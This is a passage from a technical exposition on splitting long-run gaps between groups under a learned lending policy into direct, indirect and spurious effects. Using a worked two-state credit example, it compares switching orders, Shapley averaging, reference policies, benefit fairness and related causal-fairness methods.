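The direct part is now 0.57 − 0.18 = 0.39 for A and 0.37 − 0.14 = 0.23 for B, a difference of 0.16. The indirect part is 0.51 − 0.57 = −0.06 for A and 0.34 − 0.37 = −0.03 for B, a difference of −0.03. SPE is still 0.04 and the total is still 0.17, but the indirect part has changed sign, so in this order the policy's movement of people between states narrows the gap instead of widening it.

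The reason is that loans in High keep many of B's members from falling back. If the bank refuses people who have reached High, half of B's members there fall back, so moving to High hurts B a lot. If it lends to them, as the learned policy does, only a tenth fall back. The first order measures the effect of moving to High without the loan, and the mirror order measures it with the loan.

Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) call the amount that moves from one effect to another when the order changes a "mediated interaction" in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*. It arises only if an exposure changes an intermediate variable and the two also interact in their effect on the outcome. In the lending example, the policy's decision adds 0.4 to the expected gain of a member of B in High and 0.1 in Low, and the policy puts an extra 0.1 of the group in High. The interaction for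 B is therefore 0.1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.03. For A it is 0.2 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.02. The difference, A minus B, is −0.05, which accounts for the gap between the DPEs of 0.11 and 0.16 under the two orders.

An effect can consist entirely of an interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example by Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can fight the disease alone. Measured from the untreated state, the drug's direct and indirect effects are both zero, although its total effect is not.

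If both parts are measured from the reference, they don't add up to the policy's contribution to the gap, which is 0.13. Changing only the gains gives 0.16 and changing only the movements gives 0.02, for a total of 0.18. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) met this problem in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, when they separated an action's effect through later decisions from its effect through changes in the environment. They obtained an exact split only by measuring the environmental part in reverse, starting from the world in which the action had already happened. In their simulation of a clinician and an AI assistant treating sepsis, overriding one of the assistant's recommendations would have saved a failed treatment with a probability of 0.82. Of this effect, 0.374 passed through later treatment decisions and 0.446 through the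 patient's condition.

### Crediting each decision with its consequences

The policy's contribution of 0.13 can also be divided by decision, so that each loan carries its own later consequences. The tool is the *performance difference identity*, which *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces to Howard in 1960 and to Kakade and Langford. It uses a quantity that Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define as the *advantage* of a decision: the value of making that decision now and following a given policy afterwards, minus the value of following the policy from the start. If the given policy never lends, a refusal has an advantage of zero. With $n$ rounds left, the advantage of a loan is

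$$\mathrm{Adv}^n_s(x) = \Delta(x,s) + \sum_{x'}\bigl(P(x' \mid x, d^1, s) - P(x' \mid x, d^0, s)\bigr)\,V^{n-1}_{\pi_0,s}(x').$$

The identity adds up these advantages over the states people reach under the learned policy:

$$V_{\pi,s}(x_1) - V_{\pi_0,s}(x_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\pi(d^1 \mid x_t, s)\,\mathrm{Adv}^{T-t+1}_s(x_t)\bigr].$$

We can prove this by writing the expected advantage in each round as that round's gain, plus the reference value of the next state, minus the reference value of the current one. When we add up the rounds, the intermediate reference values cancel, leaving the two terms on the left. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same argument for processes that run forever with discounted rewards.

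In the example, a first-round loan to a member of A brings a benefit of 0.4. It also raises the chance of starting the second round in High by 0.4, and a refused person expects 0.2 less there than in Low. The advantage is 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.32, and since the bank lends with probability 0.5, the first decision contributes 0.16. For B the advantage is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.08 and the contribution 0.04. The second decision has no later consequences, so only its benefit counts:

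$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.7(0.5)(0.4) + 0.3(1)(0.1) = 0.17\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.8(0.5)(0.2) + 0.2(1)(0.4) = 0.16
\end{aligned}$$

The first decision therefore adds 0.12 to the gap and the second adds 0.01. These figures regroup the amounts from the first split. The 0.12 is 0.10 of DPE plus the entire IPE of 0.02, and the 0.01 is the rest of DPE. Grouping by decision shows the bank when the gap arises, which DPE and IPE do not.

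The contributions by decision also have a practical meaning that the hybrid lacks. A bank that followed the learned policy in the first round and refused everyone in the second would produce a gap of 0.16, which is 0.12 more than if it never lent. If it also lent in the second round, the gap would be 0.17.

The split also depends on the order in which we switch the rounds to the learned policy. Suppose the bank refuses everyone in the first round and follows the learned policy only in the second. The share finishing in High is 0.1 + 0.9(0.3) + 0.1(0) = 0.37 for A and 0.1 + 0.9(0.2) + 0.1(−0.1) = 0.27 for B, a gap of 0.10. Second-round lending has added 0.06, and first-round lending adds the remaining 0.07. The identity gives this split if we swap the two policies' roles, weighting by the states people visit when refused and valuing later rounds under the learned policy. The first decision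 looks much more important than the second when we evaluate it with no loans after it, but only slightly more important when loans follow.

### Averaging over the orders

When several orders are equally valid, it is common to average over them. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a cooperative game, gives each contributor its average effect over all the orders in which the contributors could join. For the two switches in the lending example, the direct part becomes (0.11 + 0.16)/2 = 0.135 and the indirect part (0.02 − 0.03)/2 = −0.005, which still add up to 0.13. The same averaging assigns 0.095 to the first decision and 0.035 to the second.

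*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows the appeal of Shapley averaging for banks that need to explain why a forecast has moved since the last run. Replacing the old inputs with the new ones one at a time always accounts for the whole change, but the amount assigned to each input can depend heavily on the order. Shapley averaging over all orders keeps the exact total and takes interactions into account, and the analyst doesn't have to defend one order. Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, in *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), point out that following a single causal order ignores how one factor's effect depends on which others have already changed.

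In the lending example, the indirect part of −0.005 is the average of two effects, one from each order, that are several times larger and opposite in sign. The average alone suggests that moving people between states hardly affects the gap. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, an older method that divides a difference between two groups into a part due to their characteristics and a part due to how those characteristics translate into outcomes. The analyst has to choose one group as the baseline. Quintero and colleagues note that a small average over the two choices may come from two small effects or from two large ones of opposite sign, and that readers can't tell which from the average alone.

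Quintero and colleagues also show that such reversals happen in real data. Among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, the death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. With women as the baseline, differences in the patients' condition at admission accounted for 2.1 points of this gap. With men as the baseline, they accounted for −0.7 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Across 139 subsets of the data, at least one of the two parts changed sign in 27 with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained neural network. Many of these reversals could be noise, since at least one of the conflicting estimates was significant at the 5 per cent level in only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76. But Quintero and colleagues also prove that reversals can occur with unlimited data and a correct model, so better estimation would not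 remove the problem. They advise analysts to always report both directions.

Averages become harder to interpret and to compute as the number of parts grows. With one intermediate variable, Daniel and colleagues can describe a randomised experiment whose direct and indirect effects would equal the averages. With two intermediate variables, one of which affects the other, there are four causal paths and 24 exact splits, and they know of no such experiment. They suggest reporting how much the effects vary as well as their average. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* gives the number of hypothetical outcomes to estimate as *K* for a single causal order through *K* explanatory variables, and as 2 to the power *K* + 1 for Shapley values. A bank that wanted Shapley values for ten yearly decisions would have to consider 1,024 combinations of years with and without lending.

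The average is a reasonable summary when the orders roughly agree. When they disagree in sign, as here, the average leaves out an important finding, which is that the delayed effect of a loan depends on whether more loans follow. Reporting the two-way table of results takes little more effort than reporting the average.

### Changing the reference policy

Averaging also leaves the reference policy untouched, and this choice changes the total to be divided. Suppose the reference is a bank that approves everyone. A's members then gain 0.5 in Low and 0 in High, and B's gain 0.3 and −0.1. The new reference values are

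$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.5 + 0.5(0.5) + 0.5(0) = 0.75\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.3 + 0.7(0.3) + 0.3(-0.1) = 0.48
\end{aligned}$$

In the new hybrid, people move as they would under the learned policy, but each gain counts as if the bank had approved them:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & 0.5 + 0.7(0.5) + 0.3(0) = 0.85\\
\text{B:}\quad & 0.3 + 0.8(0.3) + 0.2(-0.1) = 0.52
\end{aligned}$$

DPE is (0.51 − 0.85) − (0.34 − 0.52) = −0.16, IPE is (0.85 − 0.75) − (0.52 − 0.48) = 0.06, and SPE is 0.75 − 0.48 = 0.27. The sum is still 0.17, but the policy's own contribution changes from 0.13 to −0.10, so the policy now appears to narrow the gap instead of widening it.

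Both statements are true, because each compares the learned policy with a different alternative. The gap is 0.17 under the learned policy, and it would be 0.04 if the bank never lent and 0.27 if it always did. A bank could verify all three gaps by experiment. Agreeing on the alternative would not settle the disagreement over switching order, because the two orders would still give different answers.

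The relevant alternative is often the bank's current policy. Suppose that policy is to lend to everyone in High and nobody in Low. Its values are then 0.1 + 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(0) = 0.19 for A and 0.1 + 0.9(0.1) + 0.1(−0.1) = 0.18 for B.

| Reference policy | Gap under the reference (SPE) | DPE | IPE | Policy's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never lend | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Lend only in High | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
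| Always lend | 0.27 | −0.16 | 0.06 | −0.10 |

A regulator who asks whether inequality is worse with a lending programme than without it needs the top row. A board deciding whether to replace its present rule needs the middle row, which shows that the new policy raises the gap from 0.01 to 0.17. This increase makes up nearly all of the final gap. It occurs because the present rule already protects B's members in High, while the new one adds loans in Low, which help A more.

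Always lending is the right comparison if people have a claim to the treatment and the question is how rationing affects them. Even then, the contribution of −0.10 needs careful interpretation, because the learned policy narrows the gap by withholding loans from both groups. Compared with universal lending, it lowers the expected gain of A, which would have gained more from the loans, by 0.24 and that of B by 0.14.

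Lear and Zhang's never-lend reference has the advantage of isolating what the programme adds. They call the reference part spurious because the policy that never treats anyone is unrelated to the learned one, so they can attribute its results to the environment alone. That reasoning would fail with universal lending as the reference. Of the 0.27 that would then count as spurious, 0.23 exists only because loans help A's members more than B's. A reader who trusted the label would attribute to the environment a gap that lending had produced. Using the bank's current practice as the reference has a similar defect, and because that practice changes whenever the bank revises its rules, splits from different years would not be comparable.

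Using never lending as the reference also gives some support to Lear and Zhang's order of switching. Daniel and colleagues argue that when one option is a new treatment and the other the standard one, effects are usually easiest to interpret when they hold all other paths at the standard. If one indirect path matters most, they suggest using only the splits that measure it this way. For a bank mainly concerned with delayed effects, this favours the IPE of 0.02, which values each new state as it would be without further loans. A bank mainly concerned with direct effects could use the same argument to choose the mirror order, which gives 0.16.

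## How the direct part relates to giving equal chances for equal benefit

DPE depends on state visits, chances of a loan and benefits, but a bank directly controls only the chances. Benefit fairness requires that people in different groups who would benefit equally from a loan be equally likely to get one. Lear and Zhang took this rule from *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2023), which proposed it for single decisions meant to improve an outcome, such as surgery meant to prolong life.

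### A rule for decisions meant to help

A simpler standard is demographic parity, which requires treating each group at the same rate. *FairITR* (2026) adopts it on the principle that access to opportunities should not depend on attributes such as sex or race, and cites the American Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But equal rates can be a poor goal when groups have different needs. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) gives the example of language courses for unemployed people. These courses help foreigners more than natives, so sending equal shares of both groups makes little sense.

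Plecko and Bareinboim also reject a more ambitious standard, principal fairness, which in medicine would require equal chances of surgery among the patients whom surgery would save. In their example, the severity of a cancer patient's illness is measured from 0 to 1, and surgery raises the chance of surviving two years by a third of that severity for both sexes. The men are more severely ill on average. The clinicians operate on everyone with a severity above one half. Among the patients whom surgery would save, they operate on seven eighths of the men and half of the women.

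Principal fairness condemns this policy, but the clinicians cannot tell which patients surgery would save. Even a perfect experiment would not show them, because nobody both has the operation and goes without it. If 60 per cent of some type of patient survive with surgery and 40 per cent without, surgery might save 20 per cent and harm nobody, or save 60 per cent and kill 40 per cent. The benefit is 20 percentage points in both cases, and the clinicians can estimate it. Benefit fairness therefore compares people at the same level of benefit $\delta$:

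$$P(d^1 \mid \Delta = \delta, s^+) = P(d^1 \mid \Delta = \delta, s^-) \quad \text{for every } \delta.$$

Lear and Zhang use a stricter version, which compares every pair of states:

$$\pi(d^1 \mid x, s^+) = \pi(d^1 \mid x', s^-) \quad \text{whenever } \Delta(x, s^+) = \Delta(x', s^-).$$

Suppose that level-3 and level-6 applicants in $s^+$ are equally common and would benefit equally, and that the bank approves them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If it gives every applicant in $s^-$ with that benefit a 0.5 chance of approval, it meets the first condition but not the second. Meeting the first condition also depends on how many people are at each level, so the same policy could meet it one year and break it the next.

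Benefit fairness also need not make expected outcomes worse. Suppose a hospital can treat only some of its patients. It could treat them in order of benefit until its budget runs out, using a lottery with the same odds for both groups to choose among patients at the margin. Plecko and Bareinboim prove that this policy satisfies benefit fairness and that no other policy within the budget has better expected outcomes. Their proof covers a single decision by a decision-maker who wants the best outcomes for patients. A bank wants profit, and in repeated lending the immediate benefit can overstate what a loan achieves, as with B's first-round loans in the two-state example (a benefit of 0.2 but an advantage of only 0.08).

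### Why the groups' benefits differ

The surgery policy satisfies benefit fairness, yet it operates on three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women. Plecko and Bareinboim think the clinicians should then ask why men benefit more. They split the difference in average benefit into a direct effect of sex, an indirect effect through severity, and a spurious part due to common causes. In the example, the entire difference comes through severity, because women have regular screening tests and are diagnosed earlier.

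If the clinicians consider this unfair, they can estimate how ill each woman would have been had severity followed the men's pattern, and choose patients by this adjusted benefit. They then operate on half of each sex. Some of the women they now treat benefit less than the men they turn away, so surgery adds about 11.6 survivors per hundred patients instead of 12.5, according to the example's formulas. They could instead rank patients by actual benefit but set a lower threshold for women, so that the difference in treatment rates stays within a limit such as 20 percentage points.

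Plecko and Bareinboim also applied the method to the records of 50,827 intensive-care patients in Boston. Doctors put men on mechanical ventilators more often than women at every tenth of the range of estimated benefit. The overall difference was 2.2 percentage points, of which 1.6 were a direct effect of sex. A benefit-fair policy that ventilated the same number of patients would have reduced the difference to 0.9 points and the direct effect to 0.1. Most of the remaining difference arose because the men were more severely ill. These figures depend on a model of how patients respond to ventilation, which could be wrong if doctors relied on signs that are not in the records.

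### When benefit fairness makes DPE zero

To connect the rule to DPE, we can group states by their benefit. Let $m_s(\delta)$ be the expected number of rounds in which a member of group *s* is in a state with benefit $\delta$. If a policy satisfies benefit fairness, everyone with that benefit has the same chance of a loan, $f(\delta)$, provided both groups have states at that level. The formula for DPE, which sums visits times chance times benefit, becomes

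$$\mathrm{DPE} = \sum_{\delta} \delta\, f(\delta)\,\bigl(m_{s^+}(\delta) - m_{s^-}(\delta)\bigr).$$

Where only one group has states with benefit $\delta$, $f(\delta)$ is that group's average chance. If both groups spend the same expected number of rounds at each level of benefit, every bracket is zero and so is DPE, even if the groups visit different states. The two groups would also receive the same expected number of loans. This is the repeated version of a result by Plecko and Bareinboim that benefit fairness implies equal treatment rates when benefits have the same distribution in both groups.

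A bank can't check this condition before it chooses a policy, because the policy affects which states people visit. In the two-state example, the condition fails badly. Under the learned policy, a member of A spends 1.7 of the two rounds at a benefit of 0.4 and 0.3 rounds at a benefit of 0.1. A member of B spends 1.8 rounds at a benefit of 0.2 and 0.2 rounds at a benefit of 0.4.

### The conflict in the two-state example

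The learned policy breaks benefit fairness only at a benefit of 0.4, where A's chance of a loan (in Low) is 0.5 and B's (in High) is 1. The bank can fix this by raising A's chance to 1 or lowering B's to 0.5.

If the bank raises A's chance, half of A reaches High after the first round, so A's members spend an average of 1.5 rounds in Low and 0.5 in High. A's direct part is then 1.5(1)(0.4) + 0.5(1)(0.1) = 0.65, and DPE rises from 0.11 to 0.65 − 0.26 = 0.39. If the bank lowers B's chance instead, B's direct part is 1.8(0.5)(0.2) + 0.2(0.5)(0.4) = 0.22, and DPE is 0.37 − 0.22 = 0.15. The whole gain gap widens from 0.17 to 0.41 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. Both repairs help A relative to B because the original inequality favoured B.

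Benefit fairness can be compatible with eliminating DPE even when the groups' state visits differ, although Lear and Zhang write that it cannot. A bank that never lends satisfies both aims, and in other cases the positive and negative terms of the sum may cancel. For instance, after lowering B's chance in High to 0.5, the bank could raise B's chance in Low from 0.5 to about 0.91, and DPE would be zero. Benefit fairness permits this because nobody in A has a benefit of 0.2. But the bank would then be lending more readily to people with a benefit of 0.2 than to people with a benefit of 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind the rule.

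In this example, giving equal chances for equal benefit conflicts with a DPE of zero if we also require that a larger benefit never brings a smaller chance. Every policy that meets both requirements has a positive DPE unless it lends to nobody. If a bank lends to everyone with a benefit above 0.3 and to nobody else, a rule similar to Plecko and Bareinboim's ranking, the DPE is 0.56.

Fair decisions and fair results can also conflict within a single round. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask when a policy that treats people with the same characteristics alike, whatever their group, can also give them equal expected outcomes. They prove that this is possible only if neither group does better than the other both with and without treatment. In the lending example, members of A in High gain 0 with a loan and −0.1 without one, while members of B in High gain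 −0.1 with a loan and −0.5 without one. A does better in both cases, so giving both groups the same chance of a loan cannot equalise their expected gains. The bank could equalise them, at −0.1, only by always lending to members of B in High and never to members of A in High.

Even if DPE were zero, some inequality would remain because SPE would still be 0.04. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin et al., 2024) acknowledges a similar limit in its "equal benefit" constraint. The constraint shares the gains from a new policy equally between groups, so it can preserve older preferential treatment.

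### A penalty for unequal chances

Exact ties in benefit are rare when the benefits are estimates, so Lear and Zhang train their policies with a penalty that also applies to near-ties:

$$\Lambda = \sum_{x, x'} \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + |\Delta(x, s^+) - \Delta(x', s^-)|}\;\bigl|\pi(d^1 \mid x, s^+) - \pi(d^1 \mid x', s^-)\bigr|\; P(x \mid s^+)\,P(x' \mid s^-).$$

The sum runs over all pairs of one state from each group. The middle factor is the difference between the two people's chances of a loan. The last two factors are the shares of each group in those states, so common pairs count for more. The fraction is a weight that depends on how similar the benefits are. It equals 1 when the benefits are identical and one half when they differ by $\epsilon$, and it approaches 0 as the difference grows. Lear and Zhang based the penalty on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that adds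 up income differences over all pairs of people. During training they subtract a multiple of $\Lambda$ from the bank's objective, along with the penalty on the squared gain gap.

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, but it also decides what counts as a similar benefit. We can see its effect by comparing the learned policy, which breaks benefit fairness, with the policy that lends only above a benefit of 0.3, which satisfies it. Using the shares of people in each state at the start of the second round, the penalties are:

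| $\epsilon$ | Learned policy | Lend only above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Very large | 0.19 | 0.50 |

With a small $\epsilon$, the penalty ranks the two policies correctly. At 0.1, the policy that breaks the rule already gets the lower penalty, because the other policy is also penalized for giving a member of A with a benefit of 0.4 a better chance than a member of B with a benefit of 0.2. When $\epsilon$ is very large, benefits no longer matter and the penalty pushes the bank towards giving everyone the same chance. Since $\epsilon$ is in the same units as benefit, a suitable value depends on the scale of the gain function.

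The penalty also depends on the choice of shares. With the shares at the start of the first round, when everyone is in Low, the learned policy's penalty is zero for any $\epsilon$, because its unfairness involves members of B in High and nobody is in High yet.

### Redesigning the gain function

Lear and Zhang also suggest designing the gain function so that the benefit in each state is the same for both groups, even if their transition probabilities differ. This would make the two aims easier to reconcile. A policy that ignored group membership would then satisfy benefit fairness, unless two different states had the same benefit. Its DPE would come only from differences in how often the groups visit each state, so bringing the groups' states closer together would tend to reduce it.

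The requirement that gains add up limits what such a design can achieve. In the two-state example, a fall must cancel a rise, so the bank can choose only one number for each group, the value of moving from Low to High. If this value is 1 for A, it must be 2 for B to equalize benefits in Low but 0.25 to equalize them in High, so no single value works for both states. With three or more states, the equations always have some non-zero solution if the bank can adjust both groups' scores, but a higher credit level may no longer have a higher score.

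A more serious objection is that the redesign can hide a real disadvantage. If the bank doubles the value of B's moves to equalise benefits in Low, B's direct part rises from 0.26 to 0.52, DPE changes from 0.11 to −0.15, and the gain gap changes from 0.17 to −0.17. The policy then appears to favour B, even though 51 per cent of A and 34 per cent of B still finish in High. If the bank equalises benefits in High instead, DPE is about 0.31 in A's favour.

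Different scores for different groups can still be justified. The same rise in credit score may take more effort from someone with insecure wages, or make a bigger difference to their life. But a bank that uses this argument needs evidence of the effort or the difference, and the fact that its scores equalise benefits is not evidence of either. Lear and Zhang partly recognise the problem, since they repeat Plecko and Bareinboim's advice to find out why benefits differ.

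Plecko and Bareinboim's own adjustment is safer in this respect. It changes which patients the clinicians choose but still counts survivors the same way, so anyone can see that it lowers the number from 12.5 to 11.6 per hundred. A bank could likewise use adjusted benefits to decide whom to approve and still report the gain gap in ordinary credit levels.

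## Other ways to split a long-run gap between groups

DPE, IPE and SPE come from comparing three policies: the bank's lending, no lending, and a mixture of the two. Most other researchers who split such gaps compare groups instead, asking how a member of the disadvantaged group would have fared in the advantaged one and which steps would have produced the difference. The two approaches can lead to very different accounts of the same bank.

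### Effects of belonging to a group

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives the split closest in wording to DPE, IPE and SPE. It splits the observed difference between two groups in an outcome $Y$, such as being hired. Group membership may affect $Y$ directly or through intermediate variables $W$, called mediators. It may also be associated with $Y$ because something earlier influences both.

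Their example is a company that hires only well-educated applicants. In their imagined society, education makes people less religious, and religious people tend to live near places of worship. Believers are therefore hired less often, although the company considers neither religion nor address. In an extreme simulation, the company hired every non-believer and no believers. Yet the usual measures of religion's total and direct effects were close to zero, because changing an applicant's religion would not change their education. A court could not use those measures to identify the source of the gap.

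To fill this hole, Zhang and Bareinboim define all three effects for people who actually belong to one group. Let $Y_{s^+}$ be the outcome a person would have had as a member of $s^+$. Let $Y_{s^+,W_{s^-}}$ be the outcome they would have had as a member of $s^+$ with the mediators they would have had in $s^-$. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s^+] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s^-] ={}& \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{s^+,W_{s^-}} \mid s^-] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid s^-]}_{\text{direct}}\\
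&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_{s^+} \mid s^-] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{s^+,W_{s^-}} \mid s^-]}_{\text{indirect}}\\
&+ \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s^+] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{s^+} \mid s^-]}_{\text{spurious}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The calculation starts with the actual outcomes of people in $s^-$. It changes their group but leaves their mediators unchanged, and then lets the mediators change too. Any remaining difference from $s^+$ must come from earlier differences between the people in the two groups. Zhang and Bareinboim call this the causal explanation formula. Their version has minus signs before the indirect and spurious effects because they define those effects for the reverse change of group. A second version starts from the people in $s^+$ and can split the gap differently, although the two versions agree if all relationships are linear.

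The formula can also reveal effects that cancel. In another of their simulations, the groups' outcomes differed by less than 0.01, while the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size and worked in opposite directions.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) connects the direct effect to the legal concept of disparate treatment, which means using a protected attribute in a decision. It connects the other routes to disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group and the decision-maker may defend it as a business necessity. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses the formula to remove chosen effects from invented applicant profiles. For instance, an analyst can remove the direct effect of sex on salary and keep the effect that runs through education.

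In the two-state lending example, the learned policy ignores group membership, so group has no direct effect on the decision. DPE is still 0.11 because it also includes the loans' effects on people. An auditor who examined only the bank's decisions would find no direct discrimination, even though lending accounts for most of the gap.

We can also apply the formula to people's final standing, treating everything up to the last loan decision as a mediator. If members of A had B's states and decisions in the second round, the share finishing in High would be 0.8(0.3) + 0.2(1) = 0.44. The direct effect is 0.44 − 0.34 = 0.10 and the indirect effect is 0.51 − 0.44 = 0.07. The spurious effect is zero, because nothing in the example influences both group and credit.

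SPE, however, is 0.04, because Lear and Zhang use "spurious" for any part of the gap that the policy did not cause. Zhang and Bareinboim would count this 0.04 among the causal effects of group membership.

### Splitting the gap round by round

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What Hides behind Unfairness?*, bring the comparison of groups into reinforcement learning. They measure a group's long-term well-being by its *return*, the sum of its rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ that gives later rounds less weight. Since the expected return is a sum over rounds, the gap in returns is too, and they split each round's share separately. If $R_k$ is the reward in round $k$, the *natural direct effect* and *natural indirect effect* are

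$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{NDE}_k &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_k(s^+, x_k(s^-), d_k(s^-))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_k(s^-)\bigr],\\
\mathrm{NIE}_k &= \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_k(s^+, x_k(s^-), d_k(s^-))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_k(s^+)\bigr].
\end{aligned}$$

The expression they share describes people whom the environment rewards as members of $s^+$ but who have the states and decisions of $s^-$. Subtracting one line from the other leaves the round's gap, so the whole gap is

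$$\sum_{k} \gamma^k\,(\mathrm{NDE}_k - \mathrm{NIE}_k).$$

Let the reward be the qualification gain, with two rounds and no discounting. In the first round of the lending example, half of B's members get a loan and would have gained 0.2 more from it in group A, so the direct effect is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. In the second round, A's expected gain is 0.1 higher than B's in both Low and High, so the direct effect is again 0.10. A's actual gain in that round is 0.21, but it would have been 0.24 with B's states and decisions, so the indirect contribution is −0.03. It is negative because more of A has already reached High, where there is nothing further to gain. The total over both rounds is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17.

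These figures differ from the 0.10 and 0.07 for final standing because Deng and colleagues treat the first round's gain as a separate outcome. In the analysis of final standing, that gain is an intermediate step, so it is part of the indirect effect.

The indirect effect can come from differences in the groups' states, in the decisions they receive, or both. Differences in state can also have several causes. Here everyone starts in Low and the policy treats the groups alike, so the −0.03 comes entirely from the groups' different chances of moving between states. To examine the environment separately, Deng and colleagues define *dynamics fairness*. An environment has fair dynamics if no arrow runs directly from group to reward or from group to next state, which means that a person's group affects neither once their state and decision are fixed.

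They test for this with the natural direct effects on the reward and on the next state. If either is non-zero, the dynamics are unfair, as they are in the lending example. But even if both are zero, the dynamics may be unfair, because these effects are averages. Suppose refused members of B in Low climbed with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. In the first round, A would do worse than B when refused and better with a loan, and with half the applicants getting loans, the two differences would cancel.

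Deng and colleagues use the test to decide when a bank should treat groups differently. If the dynamics are fair and the groups start out alike, any gap must come from the decisions, and they recommend minimizing unequal treatment. (They check for a historical difference by comparing the groups' average states, but groups with equal averages can still be distributed differently.) If the dynamics are unfair, the same decisions can lead to unequal returns, so they conclude that long-run equality requires compensatory treatment of the disadvantaged group. They built this rule into a planning algorithm, InsightFair.

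The lending example supports them. Among policies that ignore group, the smallest possible gap is 0.01, which the bank achieves by lending to everyone in High and nobody in Low. To close the gap completely, the bank would have to treat the groups differently, and starting from the learned policy, the difference would have to be large. Even if the bank always lent to B, only 48 per cent of B would finish in High, compared with 51 per cent of A, so the bank would also have to lower A's chance of a loan in Low from 0.5 to about 0.45.

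Still, unfair dynamics do not always make compensation necessary. In the altered example, where refused members of B climb with probability 0.3, both groups gain 0.3 in the first round under a policy that ignores group, so if the process ended there, equal treatment would give equal results. The argument also depends on taking equal long-run well-being as the goal. We can work out mathematically what that goal requires, but a bank or legislature has to decide whether the goal justifies treating people differently by group.

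### Paths through time

American credit law limits such treatment, and Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, build a similar limit into their method. They draw a time-lagged causal graph, with a separate copy of each variable for every round, and measure the effects of group along chosen paths. The paper Lu Zhang co-wrote with Lear borrows Hu and Zhang's notation for installing a policy and setting a group at the same time.

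Their short-term measure is the effect of group on the current decision, directly or through attributes that a lender cannot justify using, such as those involved in redlining. Their long-term measure is the effect on a decision in a later round $t^*$ that passes through people's changing states and earlier decisions. They train a policy to minimise the institution's losses while keeping both effects below set limits.

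In the simplified graph they use for training, group affects only the starting state and the decisions. To isolate the path through the states, they draw the starting state from $s^+$ but have the policy treat everyone as a member of $s^-$:

$$\sum P(x_1 \mid s^+)\,\pi(d_1 \mid x_1, s^-)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1, d_1)\cdots\pi(d^1 \mid x_{t^*}, s^-).$$

The sum runs over all the states and decisions before the last one. Subtracting the same expression with $s^-$ throughout gives the long-term effect.

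Everyone in the lending example starts in Low, so this version would give zero. If we add arrows from group to the next state, 65 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B get a loan in the second round, so the long-term effect is 0.05. The short-term effect is zero because the policy ignores group. Under a policy that always lends, both effects would be zero even though the gain gap would be 0.27, because Hu and Zhang measure access to loans rather than results.

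Hu and Zhang also treat the environment differently from Lear and Zhang. They sort attributes into two classes. "Irrelevant" attributes are ones that a lender may justifiably use and that only outside forces change, and the long-term measure leaves out paths through them. All others are "relevant", including any that decisions can change. A credit level responds both to loans and to the wider economy, so all of its movement counts as relevant under this rule. Comparing the policy with one that never lends can separate the effect of loans from that of the economy within a single variable.

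Hu and Zhang expected some conflict between their two requirements, because correcting past discrimination and treating people alike today are different tasks. Lear and Zhang cite later work by Hu and others (2024), which found that forbidding any direct effect of group on decisions can hinder long-term fairness. The minimum gap of 0.01 in the lending example is a small case of the same conflict.

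### An upper bound on the gap

A researcher can also relate the gap to its sources without a causal model of group membership. *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* (Chi, Shen and colleagues, 2022) treats the two groups as separate decision processes with the same possible states and decisions. The goal is return parity, or roughly equal expected returns for both groups.

Sometimes no policy can reduce the long-run gap between groups. This happens, for example, when one group starts in a state that gives a reward in every round, the other starts in a state that gives nothing, and nobody can ever leave either state.

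Their main theorem limits how large the gap can be:

$$\text{gap} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Bigl(\max_{x,d}\bigl|r_{s^+}(x,d) - r_{s^-}(x,d)\bigr| + R\,\bar{d}_{\pi} + d_{\mathcal F}(\mu_{s^+}, \mu_{s^-})\Bigr).$$

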